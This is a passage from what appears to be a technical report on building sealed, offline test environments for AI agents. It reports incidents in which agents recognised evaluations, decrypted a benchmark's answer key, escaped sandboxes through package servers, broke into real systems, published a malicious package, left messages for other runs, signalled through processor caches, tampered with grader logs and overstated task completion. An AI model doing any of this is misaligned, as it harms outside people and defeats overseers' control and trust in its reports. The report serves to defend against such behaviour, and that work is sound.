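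| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2 | 46.8 | 31.4 |
| MolmoWeb-4B | 75.2 | 42.6 | 32.6 |
| Fara-7B | 73.5 | 40.4 | 33.1 |

The two tests used different graders as well as different sites, so the gap in scores does not show that the copies are harder to use. The usual live grader is a model that sees only the final screenshot and is instructed to believe what the agent writes. The offline grader checks the visited pages and the database. Zhang and colleagues examined the runs under both methods and attribute the gap to the lenient live grader. It accepted answers that agents had guessed or taken from search results, results that ignored some of the requested filters, and bookings that the agents had never submitted. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the grader from that of the site.

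Emelyanov and colleagues compared what agents reported with what the event log confirmed, and found gaps of up to 41 percentage points. In the largest, the agent declared every task finished but met the conditions in only 59%. Xue, Qi and colleagues built a test called Online-Mind2Web and found that agents scored far lower on it than the agents' developers had reported for WebVoyager. Online-Mind2Web uses live websites, so a large drop can occur without any offline copy.

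There is also some evidence that skills learned on artificial sites carry over to live ones. Fan and colleagues trained a small agent on ten generated sites, then gave it 30 tasks on each of the live Amazon, Airbnb and Booking sites. The agent clearly outperformed the model it was based on, as it had offline. However, evaluators cannot use this result to convert an offline score into a live one.

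With a frozen copy, evaluators can give next year's model exactly the same test. Dates need some care because booking sites reject past ones. Emelyanov and colleagues move all the dates in a task forward by the same interval, which would be an alternative to setting the sealed system's clock back.

A sealed test can't use live sites, because their operators would see every page the agent requests and every search it enters, and those searches may well include part of a confidential task. The operator may also own the model being tested. WebVoyager includes Google Search, Maps and Flights, so testing Gemini on the live versions would send part of the evaluator's material to Google.

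The evaluator can still use live sites before it seals the system. It could write some tasks that need no secrecy, run a public model on both the live site and the copy, and grade both runs the same way. The difference between the two scores would show roughly how much the copy distorts the result. The agent's failures on the copy would also reveal missing functions in time to add them.

### Clues that give the test away

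A copied site can work perfectly and still look like a test. The most detailed evidence on what an agent can learn from its surroundings comes from UK AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* (20 April 2026). UK AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox and asked it to find out how and why it was there. At first, the only things outside the sandbox that the agent could reach were language models, through internal proxies.

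OpenClaw found references to UK AISI in domain names and certificates. It worked out an employee's full name from a username in the DNS settings and identified the cloud provider from hardware and software labels. One request to an internal service returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, which the agent used to reconstruct a history of the institute's research. UK AISI then hid its internal addresses behind another proxy, but the agent bypassed the proxy, connected directly to external services and read their certificates. The agent also concluded that it was being evaluated.

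In a fully sealed system, those direct connections would fail, but the replicas' certificates would remain readable. The evaluator should therefore choose neutral names for its certificate authority, user accounts and servers. A private authority does not prove that a site is fake, because real company networks use security products such as Zscaler, which the re-signing proxy in DDEV's guide imitates. A root certificate containing the evaluator's name would be much more revealing. Removing every detail does not solve the problem either, because an empty environment can itself suggest a test, as UK AISI points out.

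Realism can also conflict with the aim of keeping agents from relying on memory. Emelyanov and colleagues remove brand names and familiar addresses to make a model's memory of a well-known site less useful, but the unfamiliar site may look more artificial. Zhang and colleagues keep the real brands and rely on the grader to catch agents that answer from memory without browsing.

A model that recognises a test could change the result by behaving better than usual or deliberately underperforming. UK AISI's experiment does not show how large this effect is, because it did not compare scores. The agent had also been told to investigate, whereas one busy with a repair might never look at a certificate.

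An evaluator could measure the effect by running the same tasks in two versions of the environment, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. WebPageBench already does something similar with page controls. For example, it replaces a pop-up calendar with a text field but keeps the instructions and success conditions the same. If the scores differed, the evaluator would know that the signs mattered. If the scores did not differ, the model might be unaffected, or it might have recognised both versions as tests.

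## BrowseComp-Plus: a fixed collection of pages in place of web search

Evaluators can copy an issue tracker or an online shop because they know which sites the task requires. An agent with a research question may search for anything, so they can't copy every page that a search engine might return. Instead, they usually give the agent a fixed collection of documents and a local search engine. BrowseComp-Plus, the best-studied example, began as a test on the live web.

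The original test, OpenAI's BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. One asks for the name of a room that an author credited in the introduction to a bestselling book. It identifies the author and the book only through clues, such as that the author was the oldest of three children and worked as a reporter for a few years. The agent has to think of candidates, search for them and rule most of them out.

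### From the live web to 100,195 documents

BrowseComp provides answers but not the pages that support them. To find those pages for *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave each question and its answer to OpenAI's o3 model. It searched the web and listed the clues, the addresses of supporting pages and the evidence on them. o3 returned nothing usable for 124 questions. For another 137, at least one page failed to download, sometimes because o3 had invented the address.

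Fourteen students then spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions. They marked the passage that supported each clue and judged whether the documents together were enough to answer the whole question. If the documents were not enough, the students searched for better pages for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed. The students also labelled documents as "gold" if they contained the answer, even implicitly. For example, a person's list of publications counts if the question asks how many papers that person has published.

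Searching would be too easy if the collection held only supporting pages. To add misleading ones, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, sent the queries to Google through a commercial service and saved up to 100 results per query. Many of these pages match part of a question but do not lead to the answer. The collection has 100,195 pages, averaging about 5,200 words each. Each question has on average 6.1 supporting pages and 76 misleading ones.

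An evaluator with secret tasks could not use this procedure, because it sends every question and answer to OpenAI and parts of every question to Google. A large public crawl of the web would be safer, since the evaluator could download all of it without revealing which pages the tasks rely on.

### One search, step by step

In a sealed test, the collection and the search engine would be in the evaluator's compartment, and each search would be an ordinary tool call across the boundary. The harness passes the model's query to the search engine, which ranks the documents. In Chen and colleagues' set-up, the model gets back the first 512 tokens of each of the five top-ranked documents. GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question with the better of two search engines, so the results alone could add about 56,000 tokens to the conversation.

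The simpler engine uses BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. It gives each document a score by adding up the following term for every word in the query:

idf × f / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here, f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average length in the collection. The factor idf is larger for rarer words. The constant k controls how quickly further repetitions stop adding to the score, and b controls how much the formula penalises long documents.

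The other engine uses embeddings. Before the test, a neural network converts each document into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the document's meaning. During the test, the network converts each query in the same way, and the engine returns the documents whose vectors are most similar to the query's. This engine can match "eldest of three siblings" to "oldest of three children", which keyword search may miss. But the network has to run throughout the test, preferably on a graphics processor.

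Cutting documents to 512 tokens can remove the answer, though for 86.5% of the questions at least one gold document still contains it. When Chen and colleagues added a tool that opens a whole document, GPT-4.1's score rose from 35.4% to 43.6%. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centric model, uses both this tool and the search tool, and allows up to 100 turns per question.

### The same model with a different search engine

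The table shows Chen and colleagues' scores for six models with each engine. The questions, documents and instructions were the same.

| Model | Keyword search (%) | Embedding search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| o3 | 49.3 | 63.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0 | 28.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6 | 35.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3 | 36.8 |

The search engine affects the models' ranking as well as their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro beats GPT-4.1 and both Claude models with keyword search but loses to all three with embedding search. When the researchers skipped the search and gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so its main difficulty was finding the right pages.

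Some agents do better without a search engine. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the raw files with ordinary shell commands. Its score rose from 69.0% with embedding search to 80.0%, and the cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. This would suit a sealed test in which the agent already has a shell, since the evaluator would need neither an index nor an embedding network. But the agent could then read anything else stored with the documents, so the evaluator would have to keep the answers and the list of supporting pages elsewhere. The method also slows as the collection grows. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) notes that scans of a whole collection are limited by storage speed, and the paper allows up to an hour and a half per question.

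The best published result is 94.9%, by GPT-5.4 with the CORE harness. In *CORE*, Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran the model with three harnesses that all used the same embedding index, and it scored 84.7% and 91.5% with the other two. CORE retrieves 300 passages, reranks them with a second neural network and shows the agent only the most relevant snippet from each of the top ten. The agent can ask for the surrounding text. With CORE, GPT-5.4 missed only about 42 of the 830 questions, and newer models are available, so BrowseComp-Plus can probably no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

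An offline research score therefore measures the model together with the evaluator's search engine and the way the harness presents the results. In a sealed test, the model's owner cannot inspect the search engine or the harness, and could reasonably dispute a low score. The evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing a description of its search engine and the score a public model gets with it on BrowseComp-Plus, neither of which reveals the secret tasks. It could also repeat each failed task with the supporting documents in the prompt, which would show whether the model had failed to find the evidence or failed to use it.

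### Larger collections

Chen and colleagues tested whether their collection was large enough by adding millions of educational web pages, for a total of 9.8 million documents. This is about 98 times the original size, though they describe it as roughly 10 times. Qwen3-32B's score fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with embedding search but rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. The researchers conclude that the original collection is sufficient, but they tested only two weak models, which made fewer than two searches per question.

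Stronger agents score much lower on other large collections. With CORE, GPT-5.4 answered 51.3% of 232 BrowseComp questions using about 6 million Wikipedia articles. It answered 68.4% of 57 questions using ClimbMix, a collection of 553 million documents that NVIDIA assembled for training language models. These tests use different questions, so collection size alone may not explain the lower scores.

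ClimbMix is about 5,500 times the size of the BrowseComp-Plus collection, and nobody chose its pages with the questions in mind. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) adapted BrowseComp-Plus to ClimbMix. AI agents broke each question into steps and searched ClimbMix for evidence on each step. Other agents searched for rival answers, and one of the researchers reviewed the results. The first version, in August, had 57 questions. The October version has 80, only 37 of them unchanged from the original.

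Even 553 million general documents provided verified support for fewer than a tenth of the 830 questions. The true share may be higher, because the agents' keyword search could have missed evidence. Still, an evaluator that relies on a general crawl should probably write tasks from documents in the crawl, instead of writing the tasks first and hoping it contains the evidence. To keep the tasks secret, the evaluator would also have to check them with open-weight models on its own hardware, whereas Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues used Claude and GPT models.

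On the 80 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0% with keyword search and 52.5% with no tools. It could therefore answer more than half of the questions from memory and reasoning alone. When the researchers gave it supporting documents for the 12 questions it had missed with keyword search, it answered all of them correctly.

### UniACE and the omitted questions

BrowseComp-Plus leaves out 436 of BrowseComp's questions. Chen and colleagues' figures show that 137 were dropped because pages could not be downloaded, 124 because o3 supplied no usable evidence, and 175 because they failed the students' checks. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, a framework that runs seven agent benchmarks with a common harness, tried to restore the missing questions. They attribute the omissions to dead links, but fresh copies of the missing pages could restore at most 137 questions. The rest would also need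 better evidence, which someone would have to find and verify.

UniACE's BrowseComp scores are hard to compare with others because each agent had at most 20 steps, fewer than the average number of searches GPT-5 made on BrowseComp-Plus. The best of four recent models, GPT-5-mini, reached 16.7%.

Zhu and colleagues also ran two other search tests on both the live web and saved pages, using two models for each test. All four scores were higher offline. For example, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 30.6% to 68.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 71.0% to 78.5%. On the live web, the agents encountered missing pages, blocks on automated visitors and text cluttered with advertising. The offline agents also had far less to search through, because the saved pages came from the tests' own lists of reference sources. By contrast, agents scored lower on the offline copy of WebVoyager than on the live sites.

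### Storage and memory in the enclave

The following estimates assume one byte per character for BrowseComp-Plus and four bytes per token for ClimbMix, which has about 400 billion tokens. Each document has one vector of 4,096 numbers of two bytes each. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues report the size of the ClimbMix keyword index, and the figure for BrowseComp-Plus assumes the same ratio of index to text.

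| | BrowseComp-Plus | ClimbMix |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 100,195 | 553 million |
| Uncompressed text | 3.2 GB | 1.6 TB |
| Keyword index | 1.1 GB | 559 GB |
| Vectors | 0.8 GB | 4.5 TB |

The small collection would fit in the memory of an ordinary confidential virtual machine, even with both indexes. Storing a vector for each overlapping passage, as CORE does, would require about ten times as many vectors, or roughly 9 GB, which is still manageable.

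For ClimbMix, the evaluator could keep the keyword index on an encrypted disk and load only the parts each query needs. This would slow searches, particularly because a confidential machine takes longer to read from disk. The vectors would need several large servers or heavy compression. Keyword search therefore seems the practical choice for a collection of this size, although it may lower the score.

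An 8-billion-parameter embedding model and a 120-billion-parameter judge model would together almost fill an H100's memory, so the evaluator might load the judge only after the agent has finished.

### What the collection leaves out

A fixed collection goes out of date. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues dropped a question about how often Margaret Atwood had been shortlisted for the Booker Prize because the stored answer missed her 2019 shortlisting. An evaluator can avoid this problem by putting a date in each question, but still cannot use a fixed collection to test how well an agent follows recent events.

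Text collections also omit many kinds of source. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) contains 423 questions in 13 languages and classifies about 64% of them as needing something other than plain text. Video is the most common, at 39%, followed by PDFs, books and scans at 30%. An evaluator could save videos and scans too, but they would take far more space than text, and the agent would need tools to search them.

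The agent also cannot find a source that the evaluator did not foresee. In the 60-turn repair, it might search for an error message and find the answer in an obscure forum post if it had the live web. A local collection of official documentation would return only the nearest match. The agent might then score low even though it searched sensibly, because the collection lacked the page it needed.

### Published answers on the live web

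In return, the evaluator can repeat the test exactly, and the agent cannot look up the answers online. Anthropic found that preventing such lookups matters in practice when it ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp with the live web, as it reported in March 2026 in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance*.

In a run with several cooperating agents, Anthropic found 11 cases among the 1,266 questions in which the answer came from material about the benchmark. In most of them, a paper or blog post had printed the answer. Anthropic reports that in two cases the model suspected it was being tested and worked out which test it was.

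Claude Opus 4.6 went through the benchmarks it knew and sent other agents to search for ways to decrypt BrowseComp's answers. The agents had only web search, a tool for fetching pages and a sandbox for running Python. BrowseComp encrypts the answers it publishes, but its code is public. The model found the code on GitHub, read how the encryption worked, located the key and wrote its own decryption program. Its web tool could not open the encrypted file, so it found another copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and decrypted all 1,266 answers, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* recounts.

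The leaks had little effect on the score. When Anthropic blocked them and reran the 11 questions, the model still answered eight correctly, and the overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. But a block list covers only the leaks that someone has found. Anthropic's first check of a separate single-agent run missed three cases that an improved check later caught. New leaks also keep appearing. Vuong and colleagues, for example, print several BrowseComp questions with their answers in an appendix.

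In a sealed test, the agent could not reach GitHub or Hugging Face, but the evaluator would still have to search its own collection for leaked answers. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues reject any question if a single document contains both the question and its answer. Sealing the system also doesn't stop the model from using answers it memorised in training. To detect this, the evaluator can run the questions without tools, or use the method in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), which removes the supporting documents from the index and leaves only irrelevant and misleading ones. If the agent still answers correctly, it probably did not need to search.

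## Three evaluations in 2026 whose agents reached the internet

Anthropic had deliberately given Claude Opus 4.6 the web access it used to find BrowseComp's answers. In the summer of 2026, three organisations reported that agents in their cybersecurity evaluations had gone much further and acted against real people or systems. OpenAI had cut its test containers off from the internet but left them access to a package server that could still reach it. Anthropic believed that machines supplied by its partner Irregular were offline, but they were online. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. None of the three reported using enclaves, so the incidents are evidence about how networks fail, and any lesson for a sealed test is an inference.

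### OpenAI's package server

OpenAI ran each attempt in its own container, with a shell, Python, a browser and a package installer. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company controlled the network separately from the container, with settings that varied by workload. Agents got software from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted so that containers would not have to contact public registries.

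This server could fetch files from the internet, and agents could write to it without exploiting a security flaw, because many workloads shared one login. On 12 May, an agent in a training run was missing a protein database file and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own, so the server became a message board between runs that were supposed to be separate. By late May, some agents had also reached the internet through the server.

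OpenAI's staff noticed parts of this. On 27 June, they traced a security alert to agents using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After the server failed in early July, OpenAI rebuilt it, withdrew the shared login and blocked the flaws it knew about. Two days later, agents were back on the internet and writing messages in folder names. During ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, agents used previously unknown flaws to break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems in search of solutions.

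METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the message board. Within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. Evaluators normally treat attempts as independent when they average scores or calculate a margin of error. They can't do so if agents can pass findings from one attempt to the next.

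A sandbox can still reach the internet through other components after its direct connection is blocked. To check for this, the evaluator could map which components accept requests from which others. The sandbox is closed only if no chain of these connections leads from it to the outside. OpenAI had blocked the container's direct connection to the internet, but the container could still reach the package server, which could reach the internet. In a sealed test, the evaluator would also have to trace the connections from the harness, the model server, the replicas and the DNS server.

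### Package mirrors and snapshots

If an installer requests a package that this kind of package mirror does not have, the mirror downloads it from a public registry, stores a copy and passes it on. The mirror therefore needs an outgoing connection and writable storage, and OpenAI's agents exploited both.

A snapshot is a fixed set of package files with an index. Before the test, the evaluator copies it onto a disk that the sandbox can read but not write to. If a package is missing, the installer gets a "not found" error and nothing contacts a registry. With a read-only snapshot, OpenAI's agents would not have had this route to the internet or this place to leave notes.

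A mirror would be a risk even in a sealed system. The outer block on egress would stop it from downloading anything, but it would still accept files from one attempt and serve them to the next. An enclave would not prevent this, because the files would never leave protected memory and both parties would have approved every program involved.

Even a server that accepts no files can carry messages. In OpenAI's hypothetical example, an agent encodes a message in a web address that then appears on a shared index page. Any server that displays recent searches or download counts could have the same problem. The evaluator can avoid it by attaching the snapshot to each sandbox as a read-only disk, with no server in between.

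Services that have to accept changes, such as the issue tracker in the 60-turn repair, need to be copied fresh for each attempt, as some website replicas already are. Otherwise, the second agent could find the first agent's comment explaining the fix.

With a snapshot, the evaluator has to predict what the agent will install. For the repair, it can include the packages the project lists as required and everything those packages require in turn. But the agent may try to install a debugging tool that is not on the list. To find likely extras, the evaluator could have a public model repair similar, non-secret repositories with access to an ordinary package mirror, and record which packages it requests.

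Downloading only the packages the secret repository needs would give the registry's operator a clue about the task, so the evaluator should copy a much larger set, such as the few thousand most popular packages. The versions should match the date on the sealed system's clock. Some packages download more files when they first run, so the evaluator should install and start the important ones in a disconnected sandbox before the test.

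### Anthropic and Irregular: an open network that both thought was closed

After OpenAI disclosed its incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs for signs of internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of these runs led to unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. All six involved the environment of Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI developers before release.

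The tasks were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither had noticed.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching its simulated target and instead attacked a real company with the same name. Irregular's engineers had checked the fictional name when they chose it but missed a little-known domain, according to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Other customers' models also targeted this domain, and CyberScoop lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models involved in Irregular's tests. In another run, an internal Anthropic model could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. It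 stopped after concluding that the system was real.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the genuine certificate authorities that secured its connections. It also took the machines' date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged.

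Anthropic at first accepted that the models had believed they were in a simulation, but it withdrew that claim in September. It had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the run in isolation, and they classified 79% of them as evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model to recognize that a network is open and refrain from using it.

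The September assessment also added a fourth incident, found in transcripts that the first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and it brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

Reading transcripts is an inefficient way to find an open network. The six runs in the first count were about one in every 23,500 reviewed, and Irregular reports that the incidents usually happened hundreds of turns into a run. A trial of a hundred runs would almost certainly have looked normal. A program that tried to contact an outside address from the affected machines could have revealed the open connection within seconds.

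However, the evaluator would have to run the program from every machine the agent might take over, using any credentials the agent might find there. Mythos 5 reached the internet with credentials it found during the exercise, so a check from its starting container alone might have found nothing.

Attested network settings could also have exposed the misunderstanding. If the enclave's measurement had covered the network configuration, Anthropic could have compared it with the offline configuration it expected and refused to start when the two didn't match. But attestation only checks settings against the ones the parties approved, so the signed report would still have matched if both companies had approved the faulty configuration without testing it.

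The measurement also has to cover the component that enforces the block. Cloud customers often set firewall rules in the provider's management system, which is outside the enclave, so the provider can change them without affecting the measurement. For a sealed test, the parties could remove the network drivers from the measured operating system, or freeze the permitted channels in firmware, as MICA does on Arm.

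Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out new rules for partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can contact only the model's API, and the partner verifies this before every evaluation. In a sealed test, the boundary would replace the API connection, so an evaluator that already follows these rules would need to change fairly little. Anthropic also wants partners to phrase limits in prompts as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false.

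Irregular plans to agree each set-up with its customers in writing and to recheck fictional domain names before each run, since someone could register one at any time. A sealed system's own DNS server would resolve a fictional name to the replica or not at all. Replicas that use real domain names, like the copies of Amazon and Booking described earlier, are riskier in a cyber test. If the network turned out to be open and the local DNS server failed, an agent told to attack the copy could attack the real site.

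### UK AISI: internet access by design

UK AISI tested seven models in 122 runs on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 overstepped its task at a far higher rate than in Anthropic's review, although the tasks and the network access were different.

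In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub telling other agents working on the same challenge how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The sandboxes were separate, but a public website connected them, much as the package server had at OpenAI. An evaluator can't guarantee separate state for each run if agents can write to the live web.

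UK AISI says it allowed internet access because it wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have, and because the agents needed to download tools. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that the institute had used no network sandboxing and found the attacks unsurprising without it. UK AISI says that its configuration is common practice and that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, but it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

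The need for tools is the easier of the two to meet offline. The evaluator could preload the standard security tools, their documentation and a package snapshot. Records of earlier online runs would help, because they show what agents downloaded. All 19 actions took place on the live internet, so a closed network would have prevented them, but an enclave with the same internet access would not have prevented any.

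Irregular and UK AISI both argue that cyber scenarios without internet access are less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. This is a serious objection to offline tests. An agent might fail offline only because it lacks an obscure tool or a recent description of a vulnerability, and an evaluator that underestimates a dangerous model may approve its release.

But live access can also make a model look more capable than it is. In ExploitGym, as in BrowseComp, agents went online to look for the answers. A sealed evaluation prevents this but risks making the model look less capable than it is. The evaluator could treat the offline score as a minimum and report which missing tools or pages the agents requested most often. The comparison suggested earlier for copied websites, run with a public model and non-secret tasks, would show roughly how much the lack of internet access lowers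 the score.

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that by 1 October the institute had tightened its internet access controls, introduced real-time monitoring and reassessed how it designs evaluations, and that it could resume most of the work. The institute now requires a justification for internet access instead of granting it by default.

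OpenAI has gone further and will no longer let frontier models use the internet during training, Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Huxiu's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) explains that the models practise searching and browsing on real web pages that OpenAI has saved and indexed. This is good evidence that an offline web can support agent work on a large scale, but it doesn't show whether the scores would match those from the live web.

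### Tasks that became impossible offline

Cutting off internet access can make a task impossible. On 8 May, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant the task to be impossible. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried, unsuccessfully, to reach the internet through the package server. The note about the missing protein file came from a similar task four days later.

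A replica with a missing function can have the same effect. OpenAI also describes an agent that had to set a post's update time to a particular value on a local social media site, which offered no way to do this. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights and used them to change the time from outside the site. It received a reward for this, which may have taught the model to try such methods again.

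ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some of them may be very difficult rather than impossible, and agents were also more likely to use the message board when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. Still, the figures suggest that agents look for other ways to complete a task when the intended way seems impossible.

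The other two organisations saw something similar. Two of the models in Irregular's environment turned to real systems after failing to reach their simulated targets. In some of UK AISI's runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope. UK AISI says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went beyond that scope in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

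In a sealed system, an agent with an impossible task could not reach Google Drive or Hugging Face, but it could still attack anything it could reach inside the system. In the repair, that might be the harness, the issue tracker or the container with the hidden tests. OpenAI found that some models had tried to deceive the automated grader, for example by tampering with their message logs. An enclave does not protect against this, because the agent and its targets are both inside it.

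The evaluator should therefore check each task after taking it offline. A script can compare every web address in the task files with the list of replicas, which requires no internet access and reveals nothing to outsiders. The script will miss addresses that a program builds as it runs, so the evaluator should also run a known solution from start to finish in the closed environment. For the repair, this means installing both packages, opening the documentation page, logging in to the tracker and passing the hidden tests. Anthropic and UK AISI now call for checks that tasks are solvable.

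Agents also need a permitted way to give up. According to Anthropic, the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. A sealed harness could include a tool for reporting that a file or website is missing. The grader could compare each report with the request log and count confirmed reports separately from failures.

### Checking that the network is closed

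Before loading any secrets, the evaluator and the model owner could run the complete system with a dummy task and try every path out of it. The evaluator would need a server outside the system to record anything that arrives. The table lists some of the tests. A program should run them with administrator rights from each machine the agent might control.

| Possible path | Test | Result if the path is closed |
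|---|---|---|
| Direct connection | Contact the outside server by its numerical address | Nothing arrives |
| DNS | Look up an invented name under a domain that the evaluator owns | The domain's name server receives no query |
| Package snapshot | Request a missing package, then try to save a file | "Not found", then a refusal |
| Issue tracker | Ask it to import a project from an outside address | The import fails |
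| Model server | Send a link to an image instead of the image itself | The server does not fetch the link |
| Logs, metrics and clock | Send requests to these services from the sandbox | The sandbox cannot reach them |
| Other attempts | Leave a marked file or comment, then start a new attempt | The new attempt cannot find it |

The parties should repeat the tests whenever they change the configuration, and preferably before each batch of runs. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, so the tests would have to be automatic.

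Such tests find open connections but not unknown flaws. OpenAI's containers would have passed the first test because their direct connections were blocked. Anthropic therefore asks partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. In a sealed test, the model is available only inside the system, so this attempt would have to take place there, before the evaluator loads its tasks. The evaluator could use a strong public model earlier to search its own compartment for weaknesses.

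OpenAI tried something similar on its new offline environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company's strongest models attacked the containment and found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. According to Huxiu, the environment still needed connections for metrics, logs and authentication, and agents used a metrics service to reach outside addresses. OpenAI says it has fixed the problems and added monitoring.

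A sealed system can still have outside connections. Confidential Space, for instance, isn't fully offline by default because of its hourly attestation token. The parties could check the attestation once and then disconnect the machine, or run the verifier on the same isolated network. Results should leave through a separate, restricted channel after the agent has stopped.

Experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) suggest that the most capable models may need air-gapped testing, with no physical link to other networks. Unplugging the cable would complement an attested block, because it works even if the software has a flaw, and the block works even if the machine's operator secretly plugs the cable back in. OpenAI now also uses two independent layers, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.

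Neither measure would stop agents from communicating through shared hardware. In OpenAI's tests, two agents in separate virtual machines, with no network connection and no shared writable files, exchanged messages through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that both machines used. One agent changed how quickly the other could read data, and the second agent decoded the message from the timing. In most of these tests, the agents had received hints about the direction or the encoding, so the tests don't measure how often agents would find the method without hints.

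Confidential virtual machines can share a processor cache too, and both AgenTEE and Omega exclude such side channels from their threat models. The evaluator could run attempts one at a time, or run several at once on separate physical machines. The parties should also reserve each machine for the test, because another cloud customer's program on the same processor might be able to receive a signal that never passes through the network.

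## TraceLab and other measured runs: what the split costs in time

Running attempts one at a time on reserved machines slows a sealed test, and so does every message that crosses the boundary. Whether the crossings matter depends on how long the model and the tools already take. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) published detailed records of these times from their own daily work with two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Between September 2025 and June 2026, 43 developers contributed 4,265 sessions containing about 357,000 model outputs and 432,510 tool calls.

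Codex and Claude Code both log the time of every event. Codex also reports how long each tool ran, while for Claude Code the researchers used the time between the call and its result. The average tool call lasted 16.8 seconds, but most were far shorter. The 4% of calls that took longer than a minute made up 85% of all tool time. The model generated for 11.5 seconds per turn on average, and for less than 5 seconds in about half the turns.

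Some of the long calls would not occur in a test. The agents could ask the developer a question or hand work to a second agent, and the wait for an answer counts as tool time. Codex calls also took 1.1 seconds longer on average than the tools ran. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the longest of these gaps come from commands that needed approval, and an evaluator's harness would approve those automatically. The developers were computer science researchers, so other kinds of work may look different.

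### Why studies disagree about tool time

In TraceLab, tools took about 60% of the time between a developer's request and the agent's answer. Other researchers have measured shares from 1% to 90%.

Much of the spread comes from differences between the tasks. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, gave agents scientific problems, such as predicting how RNA molecules fold. Tools took 54 to 73% of the time because the agents had to run specialist models on their own graphics processor and sometimes train them first. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, found that tools took 90% of the time for an agent that carries out machine-learning experiments. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, found that the model took 71 to 98% of the time on five benchmarks, where the tools mostly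 read files and ran short commands. Tool time was highest, at almost 29%, on GAIA, a benchmark where agents search the live web. A local search engine might save part of that time.

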